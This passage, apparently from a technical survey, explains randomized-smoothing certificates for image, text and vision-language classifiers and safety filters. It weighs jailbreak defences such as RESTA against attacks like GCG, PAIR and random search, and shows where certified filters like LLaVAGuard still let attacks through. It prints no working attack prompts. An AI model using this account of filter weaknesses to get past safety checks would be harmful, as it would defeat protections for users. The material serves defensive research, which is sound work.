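The repeated 86.7% may be a copying error, since it would mean that every correctly classified image had a radius of at least 2.7. A radius of 3.9 covers most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, which are milder corruptions. Snow, frost and fog have codes longer than 5, so the certificates don't cover them.

A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions. The model had to label the material at each pixel. This task is hard, and a model trained under one fixed lighting condition labeled 37% of pixels correctly. After training with noise in the code, the smoothed model labeled 31% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, and 12.4% of pixels were certified at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes.

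These certificates cover only the images that the generator can produce, which approximate real ones. For the corruptions, the closest generated image had a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 18 grey levels. A real foggy photograph may therefore fall just outside the certified set.

The theorem compares *g*(*z*, *x*) for nearby codes *z* and the same original image *x*, but a deployed system receives only the altered image *x′*. It would therefore compute *g*(*z*, *x′*), which applies a second alteration on top of the first. The proof still holds if two alterations in a row equal one alteration with the sum of their codes. This is true of brightness shifts that add a constant to every pixel, but there is no reason to expect it of a learned generator. Wong and Kolter's certificates therefore measure how stable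 a model is when someone varies the conditions of a known photograph, but do not protect a system that receives only the altered image.

### When a ball around a word covers a real substitution

Translating a guarantee about embeddings into one about the input can be easier for text than for images. A language model's embedding table stores one fixed vector per token, so a user can calculate exactly how far replacing a token moves the embedding, without a Lipschitz constant. If several tokens change, the total distance is the square root of the sum of their squared distances. If σ = 1 and 98% of noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is 2.05. The certificate then covers two replacements that each move a token's vector by 1.3, for a total distance of 1.84, but not three, for a total of 2.25.

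The lookup works only if the noise is added directly to the table's output. After a transformer layer, changing one word alters the vectors of all the other words, so the user would have to run the encoder on every candidate text.

Whether the radius reaches any real words depends on how densely words are packed in the embedding space. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured this for 65,713 words. In BERT's embedding space, a widely used text encoder's, a radius of 2 reached about 53% of each word's five nearest neighbours and 11% of the nearest 50. In the older GloVe embeddings, a radius of 0.2 reached only 7% of the three nearest neighbours.

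Two words can be close in embedding space without being synonyms. Embeddings place words near each other when people use them in similar contexts, so "good" may lie nearer to "bad" than to "admirable". The certificate must also cover every point in the ball, and almost none of those points correspond to a word, so it is stricter than an attacker's actual options require. A more direct approach is to choose noise that resembles the attacker's edits.

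### Text-CRS and the four word-level edits

Text-CRS adds noise inside the embeddings of text classifiers. It represents a text as a matrix of word embeddings together with the order of its rows, and uses a different kind of noise for each of four types of edit.

**Substitution.** Zhang and colleagues rank each word's synonyms by cosine similarity and randomly replace the word with one of them. The probability of choosing a synonym falls by a constant factor with each step down the list. The size of an attack is the total number of steps over all words, and the Laplace formula gives the radius, with 1/ε in place of λ, where ε sets how fast the probability falls. A radius of 200 for a 50-word sentence covers replacing every word with its fourth-closest synonym.

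The theorem models a substitution as a shift of the noise along the original word's synonym list. A deployed system receives only the new word and samples from that word's list. If "excellent" replaces "good", the synonyms of "excellent" may not be the synonyms of "good" shifted by one position. When the new list is not a shifted copy of the original, the theorem does not describe the system, for the same reason as with the generator's codes.

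For reordering, the noise shuffles words within random groups, and the radius measures the total change in word positions. In the special case where the noise shuffles the whole text, every ordering of the same words gives the same distribution of texts, so no reordering can change the vote. However, the classifier then has to work without word order.

For insertions, the method shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to all the embeddings. Each text has a fixed length, so an inserted word pushes out the last word or a padding vector. Shuffling makes the position of the inserted word irrelevant, which leaves only the ℓ2 distance between the inserted vector and the one it displaced. These vectors can be far apart, so the nearest-neighbour figures above are a better guide to substitutions than to insertions.

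**Deletion.** After the shuffle, each word is blanked out with probability *p*, and the radius is measured in words. Zhang and colleagues use a formula with binomial coefficients, but a simple bound shows the idea. The noise blanks out any given *d* words with probability *p*ᵈ, and when it does, an attacker who deletes the same words changes nothing. The probability of a wrong answer after the attack is therefore at most (1 − p_A)/*p*ᵈ. With *p* = 0.7 and p_A = 0.99, this bound stays below one half for up to ten deleted words.

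The table gives BERT's certified accuracy, in percent, at the lowest and highest noise levels. Without a defence, BERT scored 93.7 on AG's News (news topics), 94.4 on Amazon (product reviews) and 91.5 on IMDB (film reviews).

| Edit | AG's News, low / high noise | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 92.8 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 87.6 | 89.6 / 78.8 |
| Reordering | 95.6 / 94.4 | 94.8 / 93.8 | 92.2 / 91.8 |
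| Insertion | 93.6 / 91.2 | 94.4 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 84.0 |
| Deletion | 94.6 / 92.8 | 93.8 / 88.6 | 91.4 / 89.2 |

These figures look much better than certified accuracies for images, but Zhang and colleagues state no minimum radius for them. The figures seem to include every correct answer with any positive radius, which corresponds to the column for radius 0 in the image tables. The reordering results show that BERT's accuracy on these tasks hardly depends on word order. Word order matters more in a prompt to a vision-language model, because "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" describe different pictures.

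For substitution, Zhang and colleagues compare Text-CRS with two earlier methods. SAFER, which draws synonyms with equal probability, scored lower than Text-CRS with BERT at every noise level. CISS, which adds Gaussian noise in a learned semantic space, scored higher than Text-CRS on IMDB at the highest noise level (84.0% against 78.8%), although Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS won in all settings. They also point out that the CISS radius exists only in that semantic space and cannot be converted into word changes, which is the same problem as the unknown *L*.

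The noise for insertion can be used for all four edits, since each changes embeddings, positions or both. Zhang and colleagues tested it on adversarial texts that five published attacks had produced against undefended models. Averaged over models and datasets, the smoothed classifier correctly classified and certified between 70% and 86% of the texts, depending on the attack. None of the attacks targeted the smoothed classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack designed for it.

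### Directional noise on token embeddings

Noise in embeddings can also serve as a practical defence for models that generate text, without any proof. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, propose RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. It works as follows:

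1. Make ten copies of the prompt's token embeddings and add noise to the user's part of each, leaving the system prompt unchanged.
2. Let the model predict the next token from each copy, and take the most common prediction.
3. Append that token, without noise, to all ten copies, and repeat for the first 20 tokens.
4. Generate the rest of the reply once, from the original embeddings and those 20 tokens.

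Voting on tokens avoids having to compare whole replies. Smoothing only the opening of a reply saves computation, and it relies on the observation that a reply beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

Hase and colleagues compare four kinds of noise for a token embedding *e*. Isotropic noise adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. Hard directional noise moves *e* only along its own direction, which changes its length but not its direction unless the noise is large enough to reverse it. Soft directional noise multiplies each coordinate's noise by the matching coordinate of *e*/‖*e*‖. Orthogonal noise is isotropic noise without the part that lies along *e*. The directional versions are based on the idea that an embedding's direction may carry much of its meaning.

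The same σ produces very different amounts of noise in these schemes. Embeddings in Vicuna-13B, one of the two models tested, have 5,120 coordinates, so isotropic noise is about 72σ long, while hard directional noise is typically about σ long. This explains why isotropic noise stopped one attack at σ = 0.04, while hard directional noise needed a σ of about 1.

The table shows, in percent, the share of attacks that succeeded and two measures of usefulness on harmless prompts. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and RS combines a handwritten template with random search. SmoothLLM is an earlier defence that randomly changes characters.

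| Model and attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | SmoothLLM | 7 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| | RESTA, hard, σ = 0.8 | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| | SmoothLLM | 66 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| | RESTA, hard, σ = 0.4 | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| | RESTA, hard, σ = 1.0 | 30 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna, RS | None | 96 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
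| | RESTA, soft, σ = 1.5 | 44 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 2, RS | None | 69 | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| | RESTA, orthogonal, σ = 0.05 | 0 | 48.9 | 36.8 |

RESTA preserves far more of Vicuna's usefulness than SmoothLLM does, though it often causes a large drop on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow exact instructions. The GCG result is the least important because a simple filter for improbable text caught every GCG prompt while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless ones. PAIR generates fluent prompts that such a filter misses, and RESTA still let through 30% to 50% of them. The best kind of noise differed between attacks, so Hase and colleagues partly chose it after seeing the results.

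Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, extended RESTA to models that read images. They add noise to the combined sequence of image and text embeddings and vote on every token of the reply. They tested isotropic and hard directional noise on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks that combine images and text, and measured usefulness by accuracy on the science questions of ScienceQA. With hard directional noise, the results were:

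| Model | σ | Attack success, undefended | With RESTA | ScienceQA, undefended | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.005 | 50.1% | 25.9% | 64.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.425 | 56.3% | 28.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% |

Isotropic noise gave a worse trade-off on both models. The defence halves the attack success rate and lowers accuracy by two to three points, but about a quarter of the attacks still work. The absolute success rates also depend on the judge, Llama-Guard-3. When Hase and colleagues tested that judge on earlier jailbreak attempts, it flagged at least half of the failed attempts as successful for every attack method.

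RESTA has no certificate, and its design makes one hard to add. Even if all ten copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share at α = 0.001 is 0.501, which gives a radius of about 0.003σ. The directional noise that works best in practice is also the hardest to certify. Hard noise spreads the copies of a token along a single line through its embedding. If an attacker swaps the token for one whose embedding points in another direction, the new copies lie on a different line and share almost no points with the old ones. The radius theorem requires the two sets to overlap, so it guarantees nothing against such a swap, however close the two embeddings are. Orthogonal noise fails for the same reason, because it spreads the copies over a flat surface that barely overlaps with the new one after a swap.

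Isotropic noise distributions around different embeddings do overlap, but a certificate based on them would cover distances between embeddings. For the image part, it would again need a bound on how far a change to the image can move the encoder's output. The evidence for RESTA therefore depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. Hase and colleagues used published prompts that attackers had optimised against undefended models, and Wang and colleagues leave tests of attacks that adapt to the defence for future work.

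## Certifying images and text that are attacked together

The certified radius for an image is valid only if the prompt is unchanged, and the word budget for a prompt only if the image is unchanged, so neither guarantee applies when an attacker can change both.

Safety filters show the problem most clearly, because some images and captions are harmful only in combination. Delattre and colleagues give an example from Hateful Memes, a dataset of captioned pictures, in which the words "Look how many people love you" appear over an empty desert. Neither is harmful alone, but together they are an insult. A filter has to read both to catch it, so an attacker can change both. The image radius depends on the share of noisy copies that the filter flags when they are paired with the original caption. If the attacker changes the caption, that share may fall, and the radius no longer applies.

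### Noise for words

Tokens are discrete, so Gaussian noise can't be added to them directly. Random replacement keeps each token with probability 1 − β and otherwise swaps it for another token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Masking works the same way but substitutes a blank symbol. The attacker's budget *d* is the maximum number of tokens the attacker may change.

As in the Gaussian proof, we compare how likely each noisy copy is before and after the attack, and look for the base model that loses the most votes. Positions the attacker leaves alone have the same noise in both cases, so they cancel out. At a changed position, the ratio of the two probabilities can take only three values.

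Suppose the vocabulary has five words and β is 0.4, so the noise keeps a word with probability 60% and changes it to each of the other four with probability 10%. The attacker changes "love" to "hate".

| Noisy word | Probability before the attack | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 60% | 10% | 1/6 |
| one of the three other words | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| hate | 10% | 60% | 6 |

Suppose the base model flags 95% of noisy copies before the attack. The worst such model is the one that flags the smallest share after it. Finding this model is a fractional knapsack problem, in which each group of copies has a weight (its probability before the attack) and a value (its probability after). The knapsack must be filled to a weight of exactly 95% at the lowest total value, which is done by taking the groups in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first. The worst model therefore flags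 all copies with "love", all with the three other words and half of those with "hate". After the attack, these make up 10 + 30 + 30 = 70% of the copies, so no base model that flags 95% before the attack can flag less than 70% after it.

In this one-word example, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text would have to flag all of the copies that contain "hate", not just half, which raises the bound to 100%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also derives this sharper bound, but computing it can take exponential time, so the paper's reported certificates use the fractional version. Models that sample their answers need the fractional version too.

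When an attack changes more tokens, the ratio depends only on how many positions in the noisy text differ from the original and how many differ from the attacked text. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) grouped noisy discrete inputs by these two counts and showed that at most (*d* + 1)² groups are needed. The particular words do not matter, so certification does not require a search through possible attacks.

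### Why masking fails against appended text

Many attacks on language models append tokens to the prompt. Padding every text to a fixed length lets this scheme cover them, because each appended token then counts as replacing a padding token.

Masking gives a weak guarantee here. A noisy copy can occur both before and after the attack only if the noise masks all *d* changed positions, which has probability β^*d*. The worst base model puts as many of its votes as possible on the other copies, which vanish after the attack. The share that survives is at least

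p_A − (1 − β^*d*)

and this can never exceed β^*d*. With β = 0.25 and three appended tokens, even a unanimous vote guarantees only 1.6%. In the five-word example, masking guarantees 35%, half as much as replacement.

Delattre and colleagues therefore use replacement for appended text, because any token can then occur both before and after the attack. This helps much less with a vocabulary of realistic size. Chen and colleagues prove that replacement is at least as good as masking at the same vote share and ordinary noise levels, but that this advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. With 50,257 tokens and β = 0.25, the noise produces the attacker's token about five times in a million, so the last row of the table is almost negligible. If the attacker changes one token and the original vote is 99%, both kinds of noise guarantee a vote of 24% after the attack.

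In tests on a safety detector built from Llama-3-8B, masking did slightly better, with an average certified budget of 6.57 tokens against 6.41. A diffusion language model first restored the noisy text, and masks probably help by showing which words are missing. Budgets this large are possible only because the detector raises an alarm when even a very small share of the copies is flagged, a choice examined below.

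A text budget can be too large. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker can change in each of 50 harmful requests before the harmful meaning can disappear, and the average was 2.12. Their detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified budget of 2.02 with replacement noise. When GPT-4o restored the masked text for a Llama-3-8B detector, the budget reached 2.76. Because this is above 2.12, the filter may be certified to keep flagging requests that are no longer harmful.

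### Keeping a random part of each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness to joint attacks by showing the model only a random part of each input. The method randomly keeps *k*ᵢ of the *n*ᵢ elements in input *i*, such as pixels or video frames. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the model's predictions. The attacker may change up to *r*ᵢ elements of each input in any way.

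The certificate depends on the probability ρ that a random selection contains no changed element. For two inputs,

ρ = [C(*n*₁ − *r*₁, *k*₁) / C(*n*₁, *k*₁)] × [C(*n*₂ − *r*₂, *k*₂) / C(*n*₂, *k*₂)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* elements from *n*. Selections without a changed element get the same answer as before, so the attack can take at most a share 1 − ρ from the winner and give at most 1 − ρ to the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the label is safe if

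p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

#### Emotions in video and sound

One test used RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors who speak with different emotions. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and the method kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. When the attacker could change eight frames of each kind, Wang and colleagues certified more than 40% of the clips. Their baseline, randomized ablation, which keeps 3,000 frames from a single list of both kinds, certified none.

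The formula explains both results. For eight changes of each kind, ρ is 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 78 percentage points. With the 100 random selections used in the experiments, even a unanimous vote proves a lead of only about 83 points. The baseline keeps three times as many audio frames, so it would need a lead of 92 points, which 100 selections cannot prove. MMCert reaches the same limit at ten changes of each kind, so its certified accuracy there was zero. Attacks that only add or only delete frames are weaker. At ten frames of each kind, MMCert still certified more than 40% of clips against additions and more than 60% against deletions.

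The audio budget is very small. Each 3.6-second clip contains 79,380 "audio frames", so a frame is a single sound measurement, and the eight frames in the budget last less than half a millisecond. Faint noise throughout the recording would change nearly all the frames.

#### Finding the road

The other test used KITTI Road, where a model uses a colour image and a depth image to label each pixel of a street scene as road or not road. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and MMCert kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Every pixel needs its own certificate, so Wang and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni method to keep the chance of any false certificate in an image at 0.1%. MMCert beat randomized ablation at every combination of budgets they tested, on pixel accuracy and on two measures of overlap with the true road. They also found that when the attacker can change more of one input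 than the other, it helps to keep fewer elements of that input.

With these settings, ρ falls below one half at about 32 changed pixels in each image, so the method cannot certify a larger budget even with unlimited samples. Counting changed pixels suits cases where a few sensor readings are broken or hijacked, but not attacks that change every pixel slightly.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors against a different kind of joint change: semantic transformations, which alter the whole scene instead of a few measurements. In its tests, models that combined sensors were more robust than models with one sensor, and the method of combining them made an important difference.

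### One threshold for both kinds of noise

Delattre and colleagues certify a filter against joint attacks that change up to *d* tokens in the text and alter the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The smoothed filter adds token noise to the text and Gaussian noise to the image, then measures the share of noisy pairs that the base filter flags.

A small example shows why separate certificates do not combine. Suppose the text noise can produce only two texts, *a* and *b*. Before the attack their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and after it they are 50% each. The attacker can also move the image by σ. If the base filter flags 92% of noisy pairs before the attack, the guaranteed shares are:

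| Attack | Share still flagged, at least |
|---|---|
| Text only | 60% |
| Image only | 66% |
| Both | 47% |

Under a majority vote, the filter has a valid certificate for each attack alone, yet the joint attack can succeed. (The example adapts a counterexample by Delattre and colleagues. Their text ratios, 1 and a large number *M*, cannot both occur, because the ratios must average 1 under the original noise.)

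The worst base filter uses a different image cutoff for each text. It flags nearly all noisy images paired with text *a*, which the attack makes rarer, up to 1.98 standard deviations in the direction of the attack, but only those up to −0.22 when the text is *b*, which the attack makes five times as common. Separate thresholds for text and images could not produce this pattern, because the image cutoff would be the same for both texts.

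#### The joint ratio

The two kinds of noise are independent, so their ratios multiply. Write *z*₁ for the noisy text, *z*₂ for the noisy image, γ₁ for the text ratio, and *r* for the length of the image change δ. The joint ratio is

γ(*z*₁, *z*₂) = γ₁(*z*₁) · exp( δᵀ(*z*₂ − *x*₂)/σ² − *r*²/(2σ²) )

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst filter flags exactly the pairs for which γ is at most some threshold *t*. For each noisy text, this is a half-space of images, as in the Gaussian proof, but its boundary depends on the text. Adding up the probabilities of these half-spaces before the attack gives the share of flagged pairs:

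F(*t*) = Σ P(*z*₁ | original text) · Φ( (σ/*r*)·log(*t*/γ₁(*z*₁)) + *r*/(2σ) )

F rises continuously from 0 to 1, so exactly one *t* makes it equal to p_A. With text alone, F would rise in jumps, which is why the knapsack needs fractions. Gaussian noise in the image removes the jumps. The share that remains after the attack is

V = Σ P(*z*₁ | attacked text) · Φ( (σ/*r*)·log(*t*/γ₁(*z*₁)) − *r*/(2σ) )

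Delattre and colleagues prove that *V* never increases as *r* grows, so checking the largest allowed image change, *r* = ε, is enough. The result is the ordinary Gaussian bound when only the image changes and the knapsack bound when only the text changes.

If one smoothed model has both kinds of noise, we can get a cruder joint bound without a new theorem. We apply the text bound to p_A and then the image bound to the result, or the other way round. In the example, this guarantees 23% or 37%, depending on the order. The joint calculation improves on both by at least ten percentage points.

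#### Computing the certificate

The procedure for given budgets *d* and ε has six steps:

1. Run the base filter on *n* noisy pairs and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A.
2. List the possible text changes up to the budget *d*. With replacement or masking, one representative change is enough.
3. For each change on the list, compute the text ratios, set *r* = ε and find the *t* for which F(*t*) equals the lower bound on p_A. Repeated halving of an interval finds it quickly.
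4. Put *t* into the formula for V.
5. Take the smallest V over all the text changes.
6. Certify the input if this value is above the decision threshold τ.

Repeating steps 3 to 6 with different values of ε finds the largest image radius for a given text budget. (An appendix to the paper prints the last condition backwards, with V at or below the threshold.) The arithmetic takes less than a second, and running the filter takes nearly all the time.

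### Memes and LLaVAGuard

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVAGuard, a vision-language model that checks content against a written safety policy. They used an image editor to remove the captions from pictures in the Hateful Memes dataset, then kept 400 memes that LLaVAGuard classified as unsafe only when given both the picture and the caption. The attacker could append tokens to the caption and change the image. A denoiser cleaned the noisy images. They set β to 0.25 and used 10,000 samples for each certificate, with an error rate of 1%.

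The main comparison covers 100 memes for which text smoothing or joint smoothing certified at least one token, so the averages leave out memes where both failed.

| Method | Average image radius | Average text budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate is only slightly weaker than either separate one. The 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token, so it cannot be paired with the 3.07. A separate test with σ = 1.0 pairs a text budget of 3.07 tokens with an average image radius of 3.21. That test probably used few memes, since all its percentages are multiples of one seventeenth.

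Certified accuracy falls quickly as the text budget grows. For three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, almost nothing could be certified. The sample size alone nearly explains this. With a real vocabulary, certifying six tokens requires a flagged share above 1 − 0.25⁶, or 99.976%, but even if all 10,000 sampled copies are flagged, the share can only be shown to be at least 99.954%. Five tokens can be certified if at most two of the 10,000 copies pass as safe.

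Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average text budget from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens but reduced the share of certified memes from 82% to 59%. When the attacker could change any token in the caption, the average joint text budget was 0.33, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Replacing a single word, such as "love" with "hate", can change what a meme means.

The much better results for appended tokens depend on the filter having the position where the caption ends, because the noise affects only the tokens after it. With that position, the filter could simply delete those tokens. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement in their text-only tests by keeping only the first ten tokens of a request fixed and adding noise to the rest.

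Delattre and colleagues also ran the method on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 image-text pairs. In just 7.5% of the pairs, the image and text were unsafe only when combined. For these pairs, the certified budgets averaged 3.62 tokens for the text and a radius of 3.37 for the image, similar to those for the memes.

They also tried MMCert's approach on 100 memes. When each copy kept half of the tokens and image patches, the average share of flagged copies fell from 100% to 12%, because a random selection often loses the word or the part of the picture that makes the meme harmful. They report that no meme passed the decision threshold. This cannot refer to the very low threshold of their main test, because the 12% average is far above it. The conclusion is probably still right, because a changed token appears in half of such selections and a certificate would therefore need a flagged share above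 50%.

Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone, because the method computes an image radius for each text budget. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 in that test.

### A decision threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵

The smoothed filter in these tests classifies an input as unsafe if the share of flagged copies is above τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 22,000, rather than requiring a majority. A certificate therefore guarantees only that an attack within the budgets cannot push the share below that threshold.

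For an image with unchanged text, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With a majority vote, τ = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(τ) is zero. With the low threshold, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, which adds 3.91σ to the radius regardless of the model. If σ was 1.0 in the main comparison, as the matching text budget suggests, the threshold accounts for 3.91 of the average image-only radius of 3.99. The filter would need to flag only 53% of a meme's noisy copies to certify that radius.

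The threshold matters even more for text. The table gives the image radius, in multiples of σ, when p_A is 99% and β is 0.25. These values come from the formula for masking, and replacement with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives nearly the same ones.

| Changed tokens | τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 5.42 | 4.65 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 5.31 | 4.40 | 3.50 | none |
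| 2 | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.99 | none |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.16 | none | none |

A majority vote cannot certify even one changed token at this β, because the guaranteed share cannot exceed 25%. Chen and colleagues found the same in their tests of text detectors, where the average certified budget fell from 1.64 tokens to zero when they raised τ to 0.1.

An attack test by Delattre and colleagues shows how much depends on this choice. They optimised the appended text and the image change against the smoothed filter itself, on 20 memes. At the certified budgets, about 74% of the noisy copies passed as safe, if the paper's discussion of its somewhat unclear measure is right. A typical majority vote would have let such a meme through. The certificate fails only above 99.995%, which the attack did not reach. (The test used 1,000 copies per estimate, too few to tell 99.995% from 100%.)

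#### What happens to harmless inputs

These certified budgets mean little without a false-alarm rate, because a filter that flags everything would have unlimited budgets. With τ this low, a harmless meme counts as unsafe if the base filter flags one in 10,000 of its noisy copies. Few classifiers raise false alarms that rarely on heavily corrupted inputs.

The value of τ comes from a test of text detectors. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each ordinary chat prompt in a set. If the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the true share it would flag was below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. They note that they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so the test does not establish a false-alarm rate for new prompts. Delattre and colleagues used the same value for a different model, with images and image noise. They checked that Gaussian noise alone does not make inputs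 look unsafe, but they report no false-alarm rate for harmless memes at this threshold. Their accuracy figures under noise do not provide one, because they appear to cover only memes that LLaVAGuard already classifies as unsafe.

#### Whether 10,000 samples are enough

To certify a clearly harmful meme, 10,000 samples are enough, because a large share of its noisy copies are flagged. Filtering an input that has already been attacked is harder, because the certificate only guarantees that this share stays above τ. If the share falls to just above τ, 10,000 noisy copies contain 0.46 flagged ones on average, and 63% of the time they contain none. The filter then classifies every copy as safe, even though the exact share is still above τ, as certified.

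Ten thousand samples are also too few to show that an input is harmless. Even if none of them is flagged, the 99% upper confidence bound on the share of samples that would be flagged is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the threshold.

A workable rule is to block an input if any of its *n* noisy copies is flagged, and to set τ to 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). The filter then misses a certified attack at most 1% of the time. The threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to *n* = 100,000, which would take 7 to 26 minutes per input at the speeds reported for LLaVAGuard. With *n* = 10,000, τ rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the image radius for unchanged text shrinks by 0.6σ. Even with this smaller *n*, the filter would block a harmless input 63% of the time if the base model flags one in 10,000 of its noisy copies.

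## Checking a claimed certificate against the attacks that matter

The meme filter's low threshold made its certified budgets look larger than a majority vote could support. A certificate's units can mislead just as easily. A radius of 0.5 is a length measured across all 150,528 values of an image at once, so it is smaller than it sounds when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### What a radius means at image size

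Adding the same amount *t* to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of √150,528 × *t*, or about 388*t*. The table converts some radii to grey levels, where 255 levels span the full range of a pixel value.

| ℓ2 radius | Equal change to every value | Number of values that can change by 16 levels | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.18 levels | 18 | 68 levels |
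| 0.5 | 0.33 levels | 63 | 127 levels |
| 1.0 | 0.66 levels | 254 | 255 levels |
| 3.0 | 1.97 levels | 2,286 | 255 levels |

An ordinary 8-bit file cannot store a change of a third of a grey level, so every altered value has to change by at least one level. An attacker who stays within a radius of 0.5 can therefore alter at most 16,256 of the image's values, or 11% of the total.

Attack papers usually state an ℓ∞ budget instead. A perturbation within a budget of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, and the maximum rises to 12 for 8/255 and 24 for 16/255. On a 336 × 336 image, the maximum for 16/255 is 37. An attack may not use its whole budget at every pixel, so the best check is to subtract the clean image from the attacked one and measure the ℓ2 length of the difference.

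Certifying against a perturbation of length 24 with Gaussian noise would require a σ of about 10, or ten times the full range of a pixel value, if the top class had 99% of the vote. Even with a unanimous vote across 100,000 samples, σ would have to exceed 6, and either noise level would make an image unrecognizable.

Feature-Space Smoothing tests attacks that can be far larger than those its proof covers. In the current version of the paper, Xia and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.27 for boosted CLIP features at σ = 0.25, down from 0.38 in the earlier version, and no image has a certified radius as large as 0.5. Their attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo can be 90 times as large as the 0.27 average.

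Xia and colleagues also attacked the certified quantity itself by pushing an image's features as far as possible from their clean direction. At σ = 0.5, boosted CLIP has an average certified radius of 0.46. The stronger of two attacks left the cosine above 0.5 for 98% of images at length 2, 58% at length 4, 5% at length 8 and under 1% at length 16. The certificate is therefore quite conservative, but the cosine falls below 0.5 for almost all images well before length 24. Classification accuracy hardly fell under the same kind of attack and was still 86% at length 16, probably because the attack pushed features away from the clean ones without steering them towards a wrong class. An attack test should therefore target the same property that the certificate covers.

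### Why the radius shrinks in ℓ∞

Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, and the only ℓ∞ certificate it gives is that radius divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the input. At σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003, or three quarters of a grey level. Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other noise might suit other norms, but in February 2020 three groups published proofs that no choice of noise removes the dependence on *d* for ℓp norms with p > 2.

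Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the shortest argument. Take a base model that adds up all the pixel values and answers A unless the total exceeds a cutoff:

1. Independent noise mostly cancels out in the total. Its standard deviation there is σ√*d*, although it affects *d* values.
2. For large *d* the total is nearly Gaussian, whatever the shape of the noise in each value. If A gets 99% of the vote, the cutoff lies about 2.33σ√*d* above the total for the clean image.
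3. An attacker who raises every value by *t* raises the total by *td*, with no cancellation.
4. The attack reaches the cutoff when *t* = 2.33σ/√*d*.

At σ = 0.5, the noise shifts the average brightness of a 224 × 224 image by only about a third of a grey level (one standard deviation). An attacker who brightens every pixel by one grey level shifts the average by three standard deviations.

A certificate based on the vote share has to hold for every base model with that share, even one that only measures brightness and that nobody would deploy, so the brightness model limits the radius for all of them. Kumar and colleagues allow for totals that are not exactly Gaussian and prove that, with two classes, independent noise from any symmetric, continuous distribution can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most σ/√(2*d*(1 − p_A)). In the example, this limit is 2.3 grey levels. For an ℓp norm with *p* above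 2, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*).

Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, does far worse against ℓ∞ attacks. The noise is drawn from a cube, and an ℓ∞ attack can shift that cube along every axis at once, which leaves less overlap with the original cube than an equal shift along one axis. Even if the vote is unanimous, the ℓ∞ radius stays below 2λ/*d*, which is 0.003 grey levels at a standard deviation of 0.5.

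#### How much noise a useful ℓ∞ radius needs

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) derives how much noise is needed to certify a given radius. The result covers any noise distribution, including ones where the noise in one pixel depends on the noise in another. For a certificate to hold for every base model, shifting the noise by any allowed attack must leave its distribution almost unchanged. For ℓ∞ attacks, this requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to the input dimension *d* for at least 99% of the input values.

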